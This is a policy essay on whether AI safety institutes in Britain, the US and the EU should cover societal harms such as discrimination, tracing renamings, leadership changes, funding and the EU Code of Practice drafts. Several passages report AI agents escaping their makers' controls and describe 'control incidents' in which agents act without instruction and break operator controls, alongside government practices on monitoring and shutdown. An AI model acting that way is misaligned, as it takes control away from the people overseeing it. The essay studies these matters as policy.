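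In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House gave NIST further instructions, including removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Many companies use this voluntary framework to organise their work on AI risk. The White House also gave the institute several jobs, including evaluating frontier models for national security risks and studying Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

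The last of these put a kind of bias back in the remit. That September, the institute reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested alongside them. Producing that figure requires testers to decide which statements are misleading and count how often each model makes them. Testing for bias in hiring is no harder in principle, so the administration is unlikely to have left discrimination out because the institute couldn't study it.

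Samir Jain, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected to the White House plan's demand that models sold to the government be free of ideological bias, saying the government should not act as a ministry of truth for AI. More than 90 organisations, including unions and consumer and racial justice groups, had backed a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the day before the White House published its own. They accused the administration of letting lobbyists for technology and oil companies write the rules. They opposed the policy's overall direction and asked for nothing specific from NIST or the institute.

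### Directors and money in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the institute's director in April 2026 and lost the post four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House intervened to remove him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The Associated Press says he was fired, while MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised where he had worked. The reason for his removal might matter to the institute because few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned at one of a handful of companies. Paul Christiano, who leads the institute's safety work, came from OpenAI, for example.

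Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over about a week later and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official indicated that his appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the institute about six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns left.

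The institute has a long list of tasks and a small staff, so without a permanent director, officials above the institute decide which tasks get done. The administration also reduced the information available to the public. In May, a month before the reported order to stop publishing, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the institute's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

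The institute gets $10 million a year from Congress and has a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Transformer therefore puts this year's total at about $15 million. It puts the British institute's funding at almost six times as much. The American institute's regular funding has not grown since 2024, when more than 80 organisations were pressing Congress to spend more on NIST's AI work. Since then, the institute has taken on work on foreign models and several tasks from the Action Plan.

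### The second renaming

On 29 September 2026, a few hours after hosting technology executives for lunch at the White House, Trump instructed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* describes the order as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI.

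NIST edited its topic page on AI the next day, and the page now appears as NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017). By 12 October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump did not mention the institute in the order, and simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation. Somebody in the administration therefore decided separately to add "Advancing" and to put innovation ahead of standards.

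The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood in late November 2026, match those from June 2025 apart from the new term and a few small edits. In the 2025 list, as reproduced by SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, the institute was to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory on voluntary standards. The later list replaces the laboratory with "NIST staff". The examples of demonstrable risks are still cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

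If Congress had passed H.R. 9497 to establish the institute in law, the institute would have kept the name and tasks in that act until Congress changed them. Trump's order covers only non-statutory documents and applies only as far as the law permits. Burns would probably still have lost his job, and Congress could still have kept the budget at $10 million.

The order may eventually have a larger effect on the remit through its definitions. For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning as artificial intelligence in existing federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, including software that ranks job applicants. But Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities of today's frontier systems and to assess whether it should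 replace the existing one. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most capable models, much of the software that worries civil-rights groups could fall outside the laws that direct NIST to work on AI.

Meanwhile, the institute has taken up a subject that is not on its task list. On 16 October, it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for dealing with incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the agencies' main concern, the "SI control incident", another term for loss of control, in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks its operator's controls. The agencies advise operators to restrict what agents can reach, to test their monitoring and shutdown procedures, and to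 resume work only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Members of the consortium, now called the NIST SI Consortium, commented on the text before publication.

NIST justified the practices by citing a recommendation in the 2025 Action Plan on responding to AI incidents, so the institute's tasks did not have to change. The practices also followed a summer of reports about agents escaping their makers' control. Discrimination has not returned to the institute's remit in this way, although some of NIST's related work is broad enough that it could cover it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, counts harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" as incidents. These could include a benefits system wrongly rejecting claimants. The institute also still asks for public comment on its drafts, most recently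 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November, which is about measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

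## How do the EU and other governments set the remit?

Unlike Britain and the US, the EU wrote effects on fundamental rights and society into a statute, the AI Act of 2024. The EU AI Office is therefore responsible for some of the harms that Britain and the US dropped. Testing advanced models does not require a government to adopt a narrow remit. Even so, the experts who turned the Act into practical instructions for developers nearly produced a narrow list of harms themselves.

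### What the AI Act fixes

The Act puts extra duties on companies that develop general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. The developer must assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

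How far these duties extend depends on what counts as a systemic risk. In the official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the definition has three parts:

- The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
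- It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, which include privacy and freedom from discrimination. Lawmakers also counted a breach of EU laws protecting these rights as a serious incident, along with deaths and the disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer whose model led to unlawful discrimination may therefore have to report it to the same office that receives reports of cyberattacks. Peter Kyle removed bias from the British institute's remit with a press release, but to do the same in the EU, the Commission would have to propose an amendment, and the European Parliament and the member states would have to pass it.

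The AI Act protects the AI Office's task better than it protects the Office itself. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, which set it up by its own decision in January 2024, and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission could presumably rename the Office or merge it with another department, but it would still have to supervise systemic risks.

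The definition is also so general that a developer cannot tell from it whether to test a new model for racial bias, or how thoroughly. Lawmakers left such details to a code of practice, which then became the focus of the argument over the remit.

### Four versions of one list

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. A company that signs it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. Independent experts wrote the Code for the AI Office and took comments from companies, governments and civil society organisations. The Code lists risks that every signatory has to assess.

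| Version | Discrimination | Privacy and sexual abuse images |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list, last of six | Not on the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory, fourth of five | On a second list of risks to consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Not one of the four compulsory risks, but companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for others | The same |

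The first draft's main list of risks consisted of cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination, according to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology, argued in its *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024) that companies would prioritize whatever the experts listed, and that the experts had put speculative dangers ahead of harms that researchers had already documented.

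CDT Europe asked for changes to the wording as well as the order. It wanted to delete "large-scale" because a company might otherwise neglect discrimination against a small minority, the kind of group anti-discrimination law exists to protect. It wanted to delete "illegal" because nobody yet knows exactly how discrimination law applies to these models, and because none of the other risks depended on a breach of the law. It proposed instead to cover bias in any decision with serious consequences for a person. It also asked to add invasions of privacy, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made without the subject's consent.

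Part of this case is weaker now than it was in 2024, when CDT Europe could point to a lack of clear evidence that AI models added much to the danger of cyberattack. Since then, the UK institute has seen models complete simulated attacks from start to finish, and it would be hard to argue today that cyberattack should rank below discrimination on such a list. But the argument for including discrimination does not depend on where it ranks.

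CDT Europe also warned that companies trying to prevent "disinformation" or dangerous science might suppress legitimate speech and research. It wanted the Code to protect free expression explicitly and to cover discrimination more broadly.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* met some of these requests in December. Discrimination stayed on the compulsory list of risks, which companies had to treat as systemic. The draft gave two examples: widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and the transfer of discriminatory patterns from a model to the many products built on it. It added a note that the category did not cover lawful expression, and kept both "large-scale" and "illegal". Privacy and abuse images now appeared on a separate list, which companies only had to consider when looking for further risks.

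The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) thought the draft was still too permissive and counted 30 uses of the phrase "are encouraged". It asked the drafters to name large-scale violations of fundamental rights as a systemic risk, but they did not.

### Why the drafters made discrimination optional

The third draft of the Code of Practice came out on 11 March 2025, according to *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) by BEUC, a European consumer organisation. The four compulsory risks that remained were cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The drafters had moved discrimination to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", together with privacy and abuse images.

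A company had to define levels of severity for each compulsory risk, including a level it would consider unacceptable. CDT Europe's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that this safeguard would not apply to discrimination while it was optional. The third draft also strengthened the requirement for independent assessment, but this did little to fill the gap, because assessors only had to examine the risks that the company had identified. A company that decided not to look for discrimination could therefore pass an independent review that did not check for it.

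Civil society organisations responded jointly to the drafters' reasons in CDT Europe's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to European Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's rights group 5Rights, the European Writers' Council and ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression.

One of the drafters' reasons was to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child abuse material, and that Meta and Google left bias and discrimination out of theirs. Companies following a Code based on these frameworks would largely be doing what they had already chosen to do.

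Those frameworks also suggest that companies wanted to concentrate on a few severe risks. Critics suspected that companies had lobbied for the change. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* described a process "buckling under pressure from corporate interests", and the signatories of the joint letter feared that the chairs were cutting the Code down to attract as many companies as possible. Companies had leverage because they could refuse to sign the voluntary code, as Meta later did, but that does not prove they used it to make assessing discrimination risks optional.

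The drafters also argued that other laws dealt better with these risks, including the parts of the AI Act that cover finished AI products. This is somewhat plausible, because a model's bias does most of its harm when somebody uses the model to make decisions about people. CDT Europe replied that the makers of those products often cannot correct bias in the model. Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment tool on a large model that marks down applicants who write in a particular dialect. The Act requires the firm to manage risks it can reasonably reduce through its product's design, but the firm cannot retrain the model. The draft required the model's developer to record how it checked its training data for bias, but not to show the firm that record.

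The hardest disagreement was over the statute's definition of systemic risk. The drafters read "specific to the high-impact capabilities" strictly, counting only risks that arise from what the most advanced models can do. This reading excludes ordinary bias, because older and weaker models discriminate too. Campaigners emphasised the later part of the definition, which mentions reach and fundamental rights. They argued that a flaw in a model that thousands of products rely on is systemic because it affects so many people.

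The drafters' reading has more support in the text than their critics acknowledged. The words "specific to" come first in the definition, and reach is part of a separate condition. But a strict reading makes the reference to fundamental rights nearly redundant. CDT Europe also had a better argument than the one about reach. It cited research which found that larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If so, some discrimination gets worse as models become more capable, and it could meet even the strict test.

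In the same month, the campaigners got support from members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act and a representative of the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the member states. They wrote to Virkkunen to reject the narrow reading. Their letter had no legal force, since only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means, but experts who favoured the narrow reading would find it awkward to contradict the lawmakers who had negotiated it.

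Both sides in this dispute cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report. The joint letter quoted the report, which lists biased outputs among the harms of general-purpose AI that are "already well established". A month earlier, Kyle had cited it on the danger from models themselves when he defended a remit that excluded bias. Yoshua Bengio, who led the report, was one of the chairs responsible for drafting the Code.

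### What changed in the final text

In *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the European Commission said it expected the final version in May 2025. The experts finished it in July. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides risk identification into two tracks.

Every signatory must assess four specified risks, essentially the four from March. It must also search for further risks in three steps: list the risks its model could pose, analyse their nature and sources, and then decide which are systemic. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the list must draw on five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. These are the five categories in the Act.

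In March a company could treat rights as a subject for "potential consideration", but the objectors won a requirement that it include them when it looks for systemic risks. If it concludes that discrimination is a systemic risk of its model, it must analyse that risk, decide whether the level is acceptable and reduce it if not, as it would for the risk of cyberattack.

They did not get discrimination restored to the compulsory list, where it had been in December. The company still decides whether a risk it has found is systemic. The disputed definition also still applies, because Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to use it to interpret the list when in doubt. A developer could acknowledge that its model is biased, reason that older models are biased too, and take no further action.

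The AI Office could make that harder. Companies must take account of relevant information from the Office and the Act's scientific panel when they compile their lists, so officials could publish evidence of discrimination by current models and then ask why a company had disregarded it, without amending the Code. The Office also suggested in a note to the second draft that the list of risks might fit better in its own guidelines, because the definition binds every developer of such models, including those that do not sign the Code. Such guidelines could settle the dispute either way, so campaigners have a reason to keep pressing the Office.

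WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, was among the groups that objected in March. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, it welcomed the final version as more balanced than the drafts but complained that the experts had put the private sector's interests ahead of civil society's requests on fundamental rights. The effect of the groups' objections cannot be separated from that of the lawmakers' letter.

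Unlike their British and American counterparts, the civil society organisations had a legal text that they could accuse the drafters of misreading. They also took part in the drafting process. CAIDP belonged to three of the working groups, and the chairs held a workshop for civil society on 24 March, less than two weeks after the third draft appeared. But participation did not guarantee influence. CAIDP had taken part throughout and still found that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

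### The international network

The institutes also coordinate with one another. Their governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco that November. Its founding members came from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Commission. They described themselves in their mission statement as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

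In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December. The members had met in San Diego the week before. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on long-term priorities and names Britain as the network's coordinator.

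The new name describes a method and leaves the subject open. Researchers can measure bias as well as hacking skill, so the members have not formally excluded societal harms. But the country that coordinates their work has told its own institute not to focus on bias, and may have little interest in proposing shared work on it. The network has since met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes that document as part of a continuing effort to make evaluations more reliable.

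Civil society organisations are not members of the network. The founders were all AI safety institutes or offices with a government mandate, so a rights group that wants the network to study discrimination has to persuade a member government to raise it.

The network's choice of subjects could also affect the EU's list of risks. Samwald and colleagues identified the network, under its former name, as a possible source of information for companies compiling their lists, provided that the AI Office endorses it for that purpose. If its members publish much about cyberattacks and loss of control but little about discrimination, companies in Europe will have more official evidence for the risks they must assess than for those they may leave out.

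## Should societal harms be part of the remit?

Nobody has given a good principled reason for leaving societal harms out of an institute's remit. The practical reasons are better, and they apply more to the small American institute than to the British one. The least convincing practical reason is that a narrow remit helps an institute keep politicians' support, because politicians narrowed the remits of both institutes and only the British one has prospered since.

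### What counts as safety

The most careful argument for a broad remit comes from two philosophers, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?* It runs roughly as follows:

1. A good definition of AI safety should explain what the field's accepted research has in common, and using it should help to reduce the harm AI does.
2. Defining AI safety as work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI passes both tests better than any narrower definition.
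3. Research on bias, privacy and misinformation aims to reduce harm from AI.
4. This research therefore belongs to AI safety, just as research on weapons or loss of control does.

Most of the argument is in step 2. On what the field has in common, Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text they learned from contained both. On reducing harm, they compare a research community that ranks every project by the harm it is expected to prevent with one that considers only future catastrophes. They argue that the second will pass over some projects that would have done more good and will keep some useful experts out of policy discussions.

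One worry is that a broad definition of AI safety could draw effort away from the worst dangers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, although they suspect it wouldn't prevent the most.

Their argument is about a research field, however, which can include everything because it has many funders and thousands of people, while an institute has one budget. Heart surgery is part of medicine, but not every clinic should offer it. An institute that adopted their rule and ranked its projects by harm prevented might still test mostly for weapons and loss of control. They do rule out dismissing bias on the ground that it isn't really a safety issue. The British and American governments have made that point less useful to campaigners by removing the word "safety" from their institutes'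 names.

"Security" is an awkward replacement for "safety" because it suggests an enemy. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, the Center for AI Policy accepted the new British name but compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the safety of the plane. It wanted the American institute to study technical faults as well, because a model that malfunctions in a power grid or a financial market could do enormous damage without any malicious user. But a recruitment model that marks down older applicants is also malfunctioning. Anyone who wants the remit to cover faults but not discrimination has to say how large or what kind of harm a fault must cause to count.

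### Harms that researchers have already documented

Campaigners also argue that harms people already suffer should come before harms that experts predict. In Brussels they cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report in support.

The 2026 edition is much less useful to them. After a consultation, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous edition also addressed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the new one leaves such broader concerns to other assessments, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel. The change doesn't retract the earlier findings, but anyone who wants to cite the series on bias now has to use the older edition. The UK institute supplies part of the secretariat, though the independent writers had full discretion over the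 content.

Manipulation is still in the 2026 edition, which treats it as malicious use. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. They also kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy, so their idea of an emerging risk is wider than weapons and hacking. They find many documented cases of scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is, which can make such harms hard to rank against others.

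They narrowed the report on the grounds that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. That is also a good reply to the campaigners. If everyone already accepts that models are biased, another study showing it adds little, and the government would do better to spend the money on stopping the harm.

This reply is effective against people who want research on bias simply because bias is proven, but less so against people who want current measurements. An employer can learn little about a model released last month from a finding about a 2023 model, and the dialect research that CDT Europe cited in Brussels suggests that some prejudice gets worse as models get larger. The better argument for a broad remit is that the evidence goes out of date quickly, so somebody has to keep collecting it.

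### Access and public trust

The UK institute examines models before their release, which no other public body in Britain can do. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. If the institute doesn't look for discrimination at that stage, no other British authority will, and other companies may have built the model into thousands of products by the time outsiders find the problem.

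On the other hand, much research on bias can wait until a model is released. A university can then send a public chatbot ten thousand invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The delay does some harm, but much less than it would if the model could help someone make a pathogen. Early access would still help with bias, because a developer can correct a model more easily before other firms depend on it. This is a reason for the institute to add some discrimination tests to those it already runs before a release, but not to become the main centre for such research. Tests run in a government laboratory may also reveal little about hiring in practice.

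The argument from public trust has less evidence behind it. The fear is that people judge AI by what happens to them, such as a refused loan or a faked video, and will distrust an official body that ignores such harms. Full Fact touched on this argument when it criticised the British change.

This may be true, but it is a prediction about public opinion, and Peter Kyle predicted the opposite when he claimed that the public expected the change. Neither side produced a survey. Most people have probably never heard of either institute, so an institute's remit can't affect their trust in AI much. The remit could matter more if ministers start using the institute's test results to reassure the public.

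### Too few specialists

The most common argument for a narrow remit is that few people can test a frontier model for severe risks, and an institute shouldn't give them anything else to do. Several American think tanks have made this argument while asking for a bigger institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed expanding the US institute and giving it "a clear mandate focused on large-scale AI risks", starting with tests for dangerous capabilities. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources*, a June 2026 article in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine, *City Journal*, similarly said the institute "has the right focus but needs more capacity".

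These groups don't all mean the same thing by focus. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) recommended an institute for "specific, realistic risks relating to national security and public safety harms". It counted persuasive disinformation among the real risks and dismissed out-of-control AI as a speculative distraction. Nineteen months later, after AI agents had repeatedly escaped their makers' controls, NIST published practices for dealing with such incidents. The dismissal shows how a narrow remit can leave out a risk that soon proves serious.

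The institutes are also short of particular skills. Biologists who check a model's answers about viruses and social scientists who study hiring couldn't easily do each other's work, so they compete for money more than for the same posts. That competition is severe at the small US institute, where a team on discrimination would visibly reduce other work. The UK institute is bigger and richer, so it could afford a small team. The team would still take up some of its directors' limited attention, but that is a smaller drawback.

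Advocates of a focused remit also tend to want an extra task added to it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the UK institute's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset, and don't want it to become a research funder or lead the use of AI in public services. But they also want it to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, which they acknowledge would require ministers to widen its remit. If an institute can spare people to help an industry grow, a shortage of specialists can't be the whole reason for leaving out discrimination.

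### Bias, censorship and the threat of abolition

In early 2025, Dean Ball, an American policy writer, argued on political grounds for a narrow remit in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. He called the Biden administration's idea of AI safety "hopelessly broad" because it ran from algorithmic bias and misinformation to human extinction. He thought this breadth made effective policy impossible and safety a partisan subject. When Google's Gemini model produced pictures of black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazis, critics could blame "AI safety policy", rightly in Ball's view, and an institute that tests for bioweapons had to defend itself over the pictures too.

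Republican attacks on the institute bear this out. In July 2024 Ted Cruz complained that the Senate bill to give it a legal basis "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute", as MeriTalk reported. He had just criticised a NIST document that listed misinformation, environmental impacts and the amplification of social biases among the risks of generative AI. He also alleged that other NIST guidance, which told developers to watch for harmful output from their models, had implications for freedom of speech. Critics had already accused the federal cybersecurity agency of censorship over its work on election misinformation. The agency's officials denied ever telling social media companies to regulate speech, according to MeriTalk.

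Ball's account also contains the best evidence against his conclusion. He knew of no document from the US institute that he would call "woke". Most of its staff worried about catastrophic risks, and the work on bias and misinformation belonged to NIST, its parent agency, so the institute was attacked for work it had hardly done. This could mean that even a nominal connection with bias is dangerous and an institute should cut it completely. But it is equally possible that opponents will judge an institute by its name and parent agency whatever it works on, in which case a narrower remit offers only limited protection.

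According to Brookings, NIST has ranked face recognition systems since 2017 by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races. The programme began under Trump and continued under Biden. It helps that the results are about accuracy, which customers of any politics want to know, and that companies submit their systems voluntarily. A remit to report error rates for different groups might attract less hostility than one to fight bias, even if the testers did much the same work.

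The US institute still made political judgements about speech after it dropped discrimination from its remit. Within months it was counting how often Chinese models repeated Communist Party narratives. And if an institute gives up whatever its opponents attack, they have good reason to attack something else. Loss of control was already an easy target in 2025, since even Brookings, which wanted to keep the institute, called it a "science fantasy". The Commerce Department's task list that June omitted both loss of control and discrimination.

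### What companies and the state bring

Developers voluntarily let the institutes test their models, with particular dangers in mind. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Rob Reich, who worked at the US institute, recalls that the White House negotiated early access in 2023 "chiefly" for national security concerns such as biological and chemical weapons. A company might well regard tests for discrimination as outside that agreement. It has little to gain from an official finding that its model is racist, and could stop submitting models for testing.

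There is little sign that merely including societal harms in an institute's remit deters companies from cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the US institute in August 2024, when its remit still included discrimination, and that autumn they let the US and British institutes test new models. But neither institute tested those models for bias, so nobody knows how the companies would have reacted to such tests.

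A narrow remit doesn't guarantee access either. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute regained access after 17 days. It had dropped bias from its remit more than a year and a half earlier, so work on bias can't have been the reason for the interruption. Treating models as a matter of national security may make such interruptions more likely, because it gives governments a reason to keep models from each other.

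The argument based on the state's special position is stronger. Ball thinks assessing dangers such as engineered diseases and large cyberattacks is obviously a job for government. To judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous, a tester may need classified information, which a university or a charity can't get. Hardly anyone else can take over that work if the institute neglects it, whereas many outside researchers can study bias in a released model.

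This seems to me the best reason for a narrow remit, so it is worth being clear about how far it goes.

The argument for leaving work on bias to others is about what an institute should do first, and it doesn't rule out other work. The state also has information about some societal harms that outsiders lack, such as records of its own decisions on benefits. The argument also assumes that somebody outside the institute will do the work on bias, which depends on other regulators and on who pays.

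### Does a narrow remit protect an institute?

The remits of the British and American institutes both shrank in the first half of 2025. Since then, the British institute has gained funding and the prime minister's attention, while the American one has lost two directors and stopped publishing its research.

The British and American institutes differ in influence at least as much as in funding. Transformer reports that when the US administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the US institute seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its results had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers and cabinet members fought over among themselves. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American one found.

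One clear failure shows that a narrow remit doesn't guarantee an institute's standing, but it doesn't show that narrowing was useless. Nobody knows what would have happened to a US institute that kept discrimination in its remit, and the administration might have closed it. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported in February that staff at the existing US institute were bracing for dismissal. Ball explains that a White House memo had suggested agencies consider firing probationary employees, who made up virtually all of the institute's staff.

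The threat of abolition passed before the Commerce Department issued the narrower task list in June, so the institute got through the most dangerous months under its old public remit. However, NIST had already removed fairness from the consortium's research agreement in March, and officials may have spared the institute because they expected to change it. On balance, dropping work on discrimination probably made abolition less likely in Washington, but it did not win the institute any influence.

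The British case doesn't show that narrowing the remit brings success either. The extra money came twenty months after the change, following a series of alarming incidents with AI agents. The UK institute also started with much more money than the American one and had closer links to the head of government. The US institute lost a director because of the White House's hostility to Anthropic. Differences like these could explain most of what happened without any reference to bias. The EU AI Office kept fundamental rights in its remit and still exists, but it is backed by a statute, so it doesn't show how a broad remit fares without one.

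### Military interests, and the case for regulation first

Some critics object to the security remit because of the military ties it brings. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* described the UK institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. AI Now thinks frontier models are dangerous in these settings because they are vulnerable to cyberattack. An institute that depends on military partners may also find it hard to tell them that a model isn't fit for military use.

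Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* also raises concerns about science, arguing that a national security approach puts up borders between countries and affects what their researchers study. This approach also encourages secrecy, and hospitals and employers can't use findings that nobody may publish.

Defence scientists' knowledge of weapons is a common and fair reason for involving them in testing, but it doesn't resolve the conflict of interest. Adding bias to the remit wouldn't resolve it either, since an institute can study hiring software and still be too close to the army. Rules on publication and on who may direct the institute's work would address the conflict more directly.

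Other critics think the argument about remits distracts from regulation. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies is legally required to listen to the US institute. If officials and companies can ignore its findings on cyberattacks, they can ignore findings on discrimination even more easily.

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives a reason to think that testing would often miss societal harms. If an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons connected with her race, it is still working safely by the usual standards, because it hasn't crashed or been hacked. The applicant normally has to prove that she was wronged, but she can't if the system gives no reasons. He wants developers to disclose their code, their training data, the objectives they build in and the grounds for each decision. Without this disclosure, he fears, a "safe" label would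 make harmful systems look respectable. Adding discrimination to the remit of an institute that can't require this disclosure could make the problem worse if companies advertised their cooperation with the institute as proof of fairness.

Ball, who opposes heavy regulation, explains why regulators might still want the institute's help. He imagines a hospital that wants to buy an AI system for its records. The state regulator tells the hospital to do a good job and write a report on how, but neither of them can say what a good job is. Somebody has to develop the measurements before a rule can be specific, and he thought the US institute could help do that. Similarly, a regulator with the power to punish an employer for discrimination still needs a reliable way to tell whether hiring software treats people differently. But a right to an explanation would probably help a rejected applicant more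 than including bias in an institute's remit.

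## Can a central institute measure societal harms?

An institute can measure some societal harms in a laboratory. The UK institute has measured how far chatbots change people's political opinions, and an American civil-rights group has measured how chatbots treat home buyers of different races. But no institute can tell from a model alone whether an employer who uses it will discriminate, because that also depends on what the employer does with it.

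### How one model can pass and fail

The main technical objection to a broad remit is that discrimination depends on where and how people use a model, so testing the model by itself may reveal little.

Suppose a model scores job applicants out of 100, and 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. Scores in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging 60 in group A and 57 in group B. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law, compares the groups' selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who get through. If the lower rate is less than four-fifths of the higher, the employer may have to justify the process.

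| Cut-off score | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio of rates | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 841 (84.1%) | 758 (75.8%) | 0.90 | Pass |
| 70 | 159 (15.9%) | 97 (9.7%) | 0.61 | Fail |

The model and the applicants are the same in both rows. A three-point gap matters little when most people get through, but a lot when only the highest scorers do. The result also depends on what the rule counts. At the cut-off of 50, the employer rejects 242 people from group B and 159 from group A. Members of group B are therefore about one and a half times as likely to be rejected, yet the employer still satisfies the rule.

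An institute with these scores could publish the ratio at every cut-off, which would warn the stricter employer. But the three-point gap itself depends on who applied and for what job. The model might score both groups equally for warehouse work and unequally for legal work, and nobody can test every job in advance.

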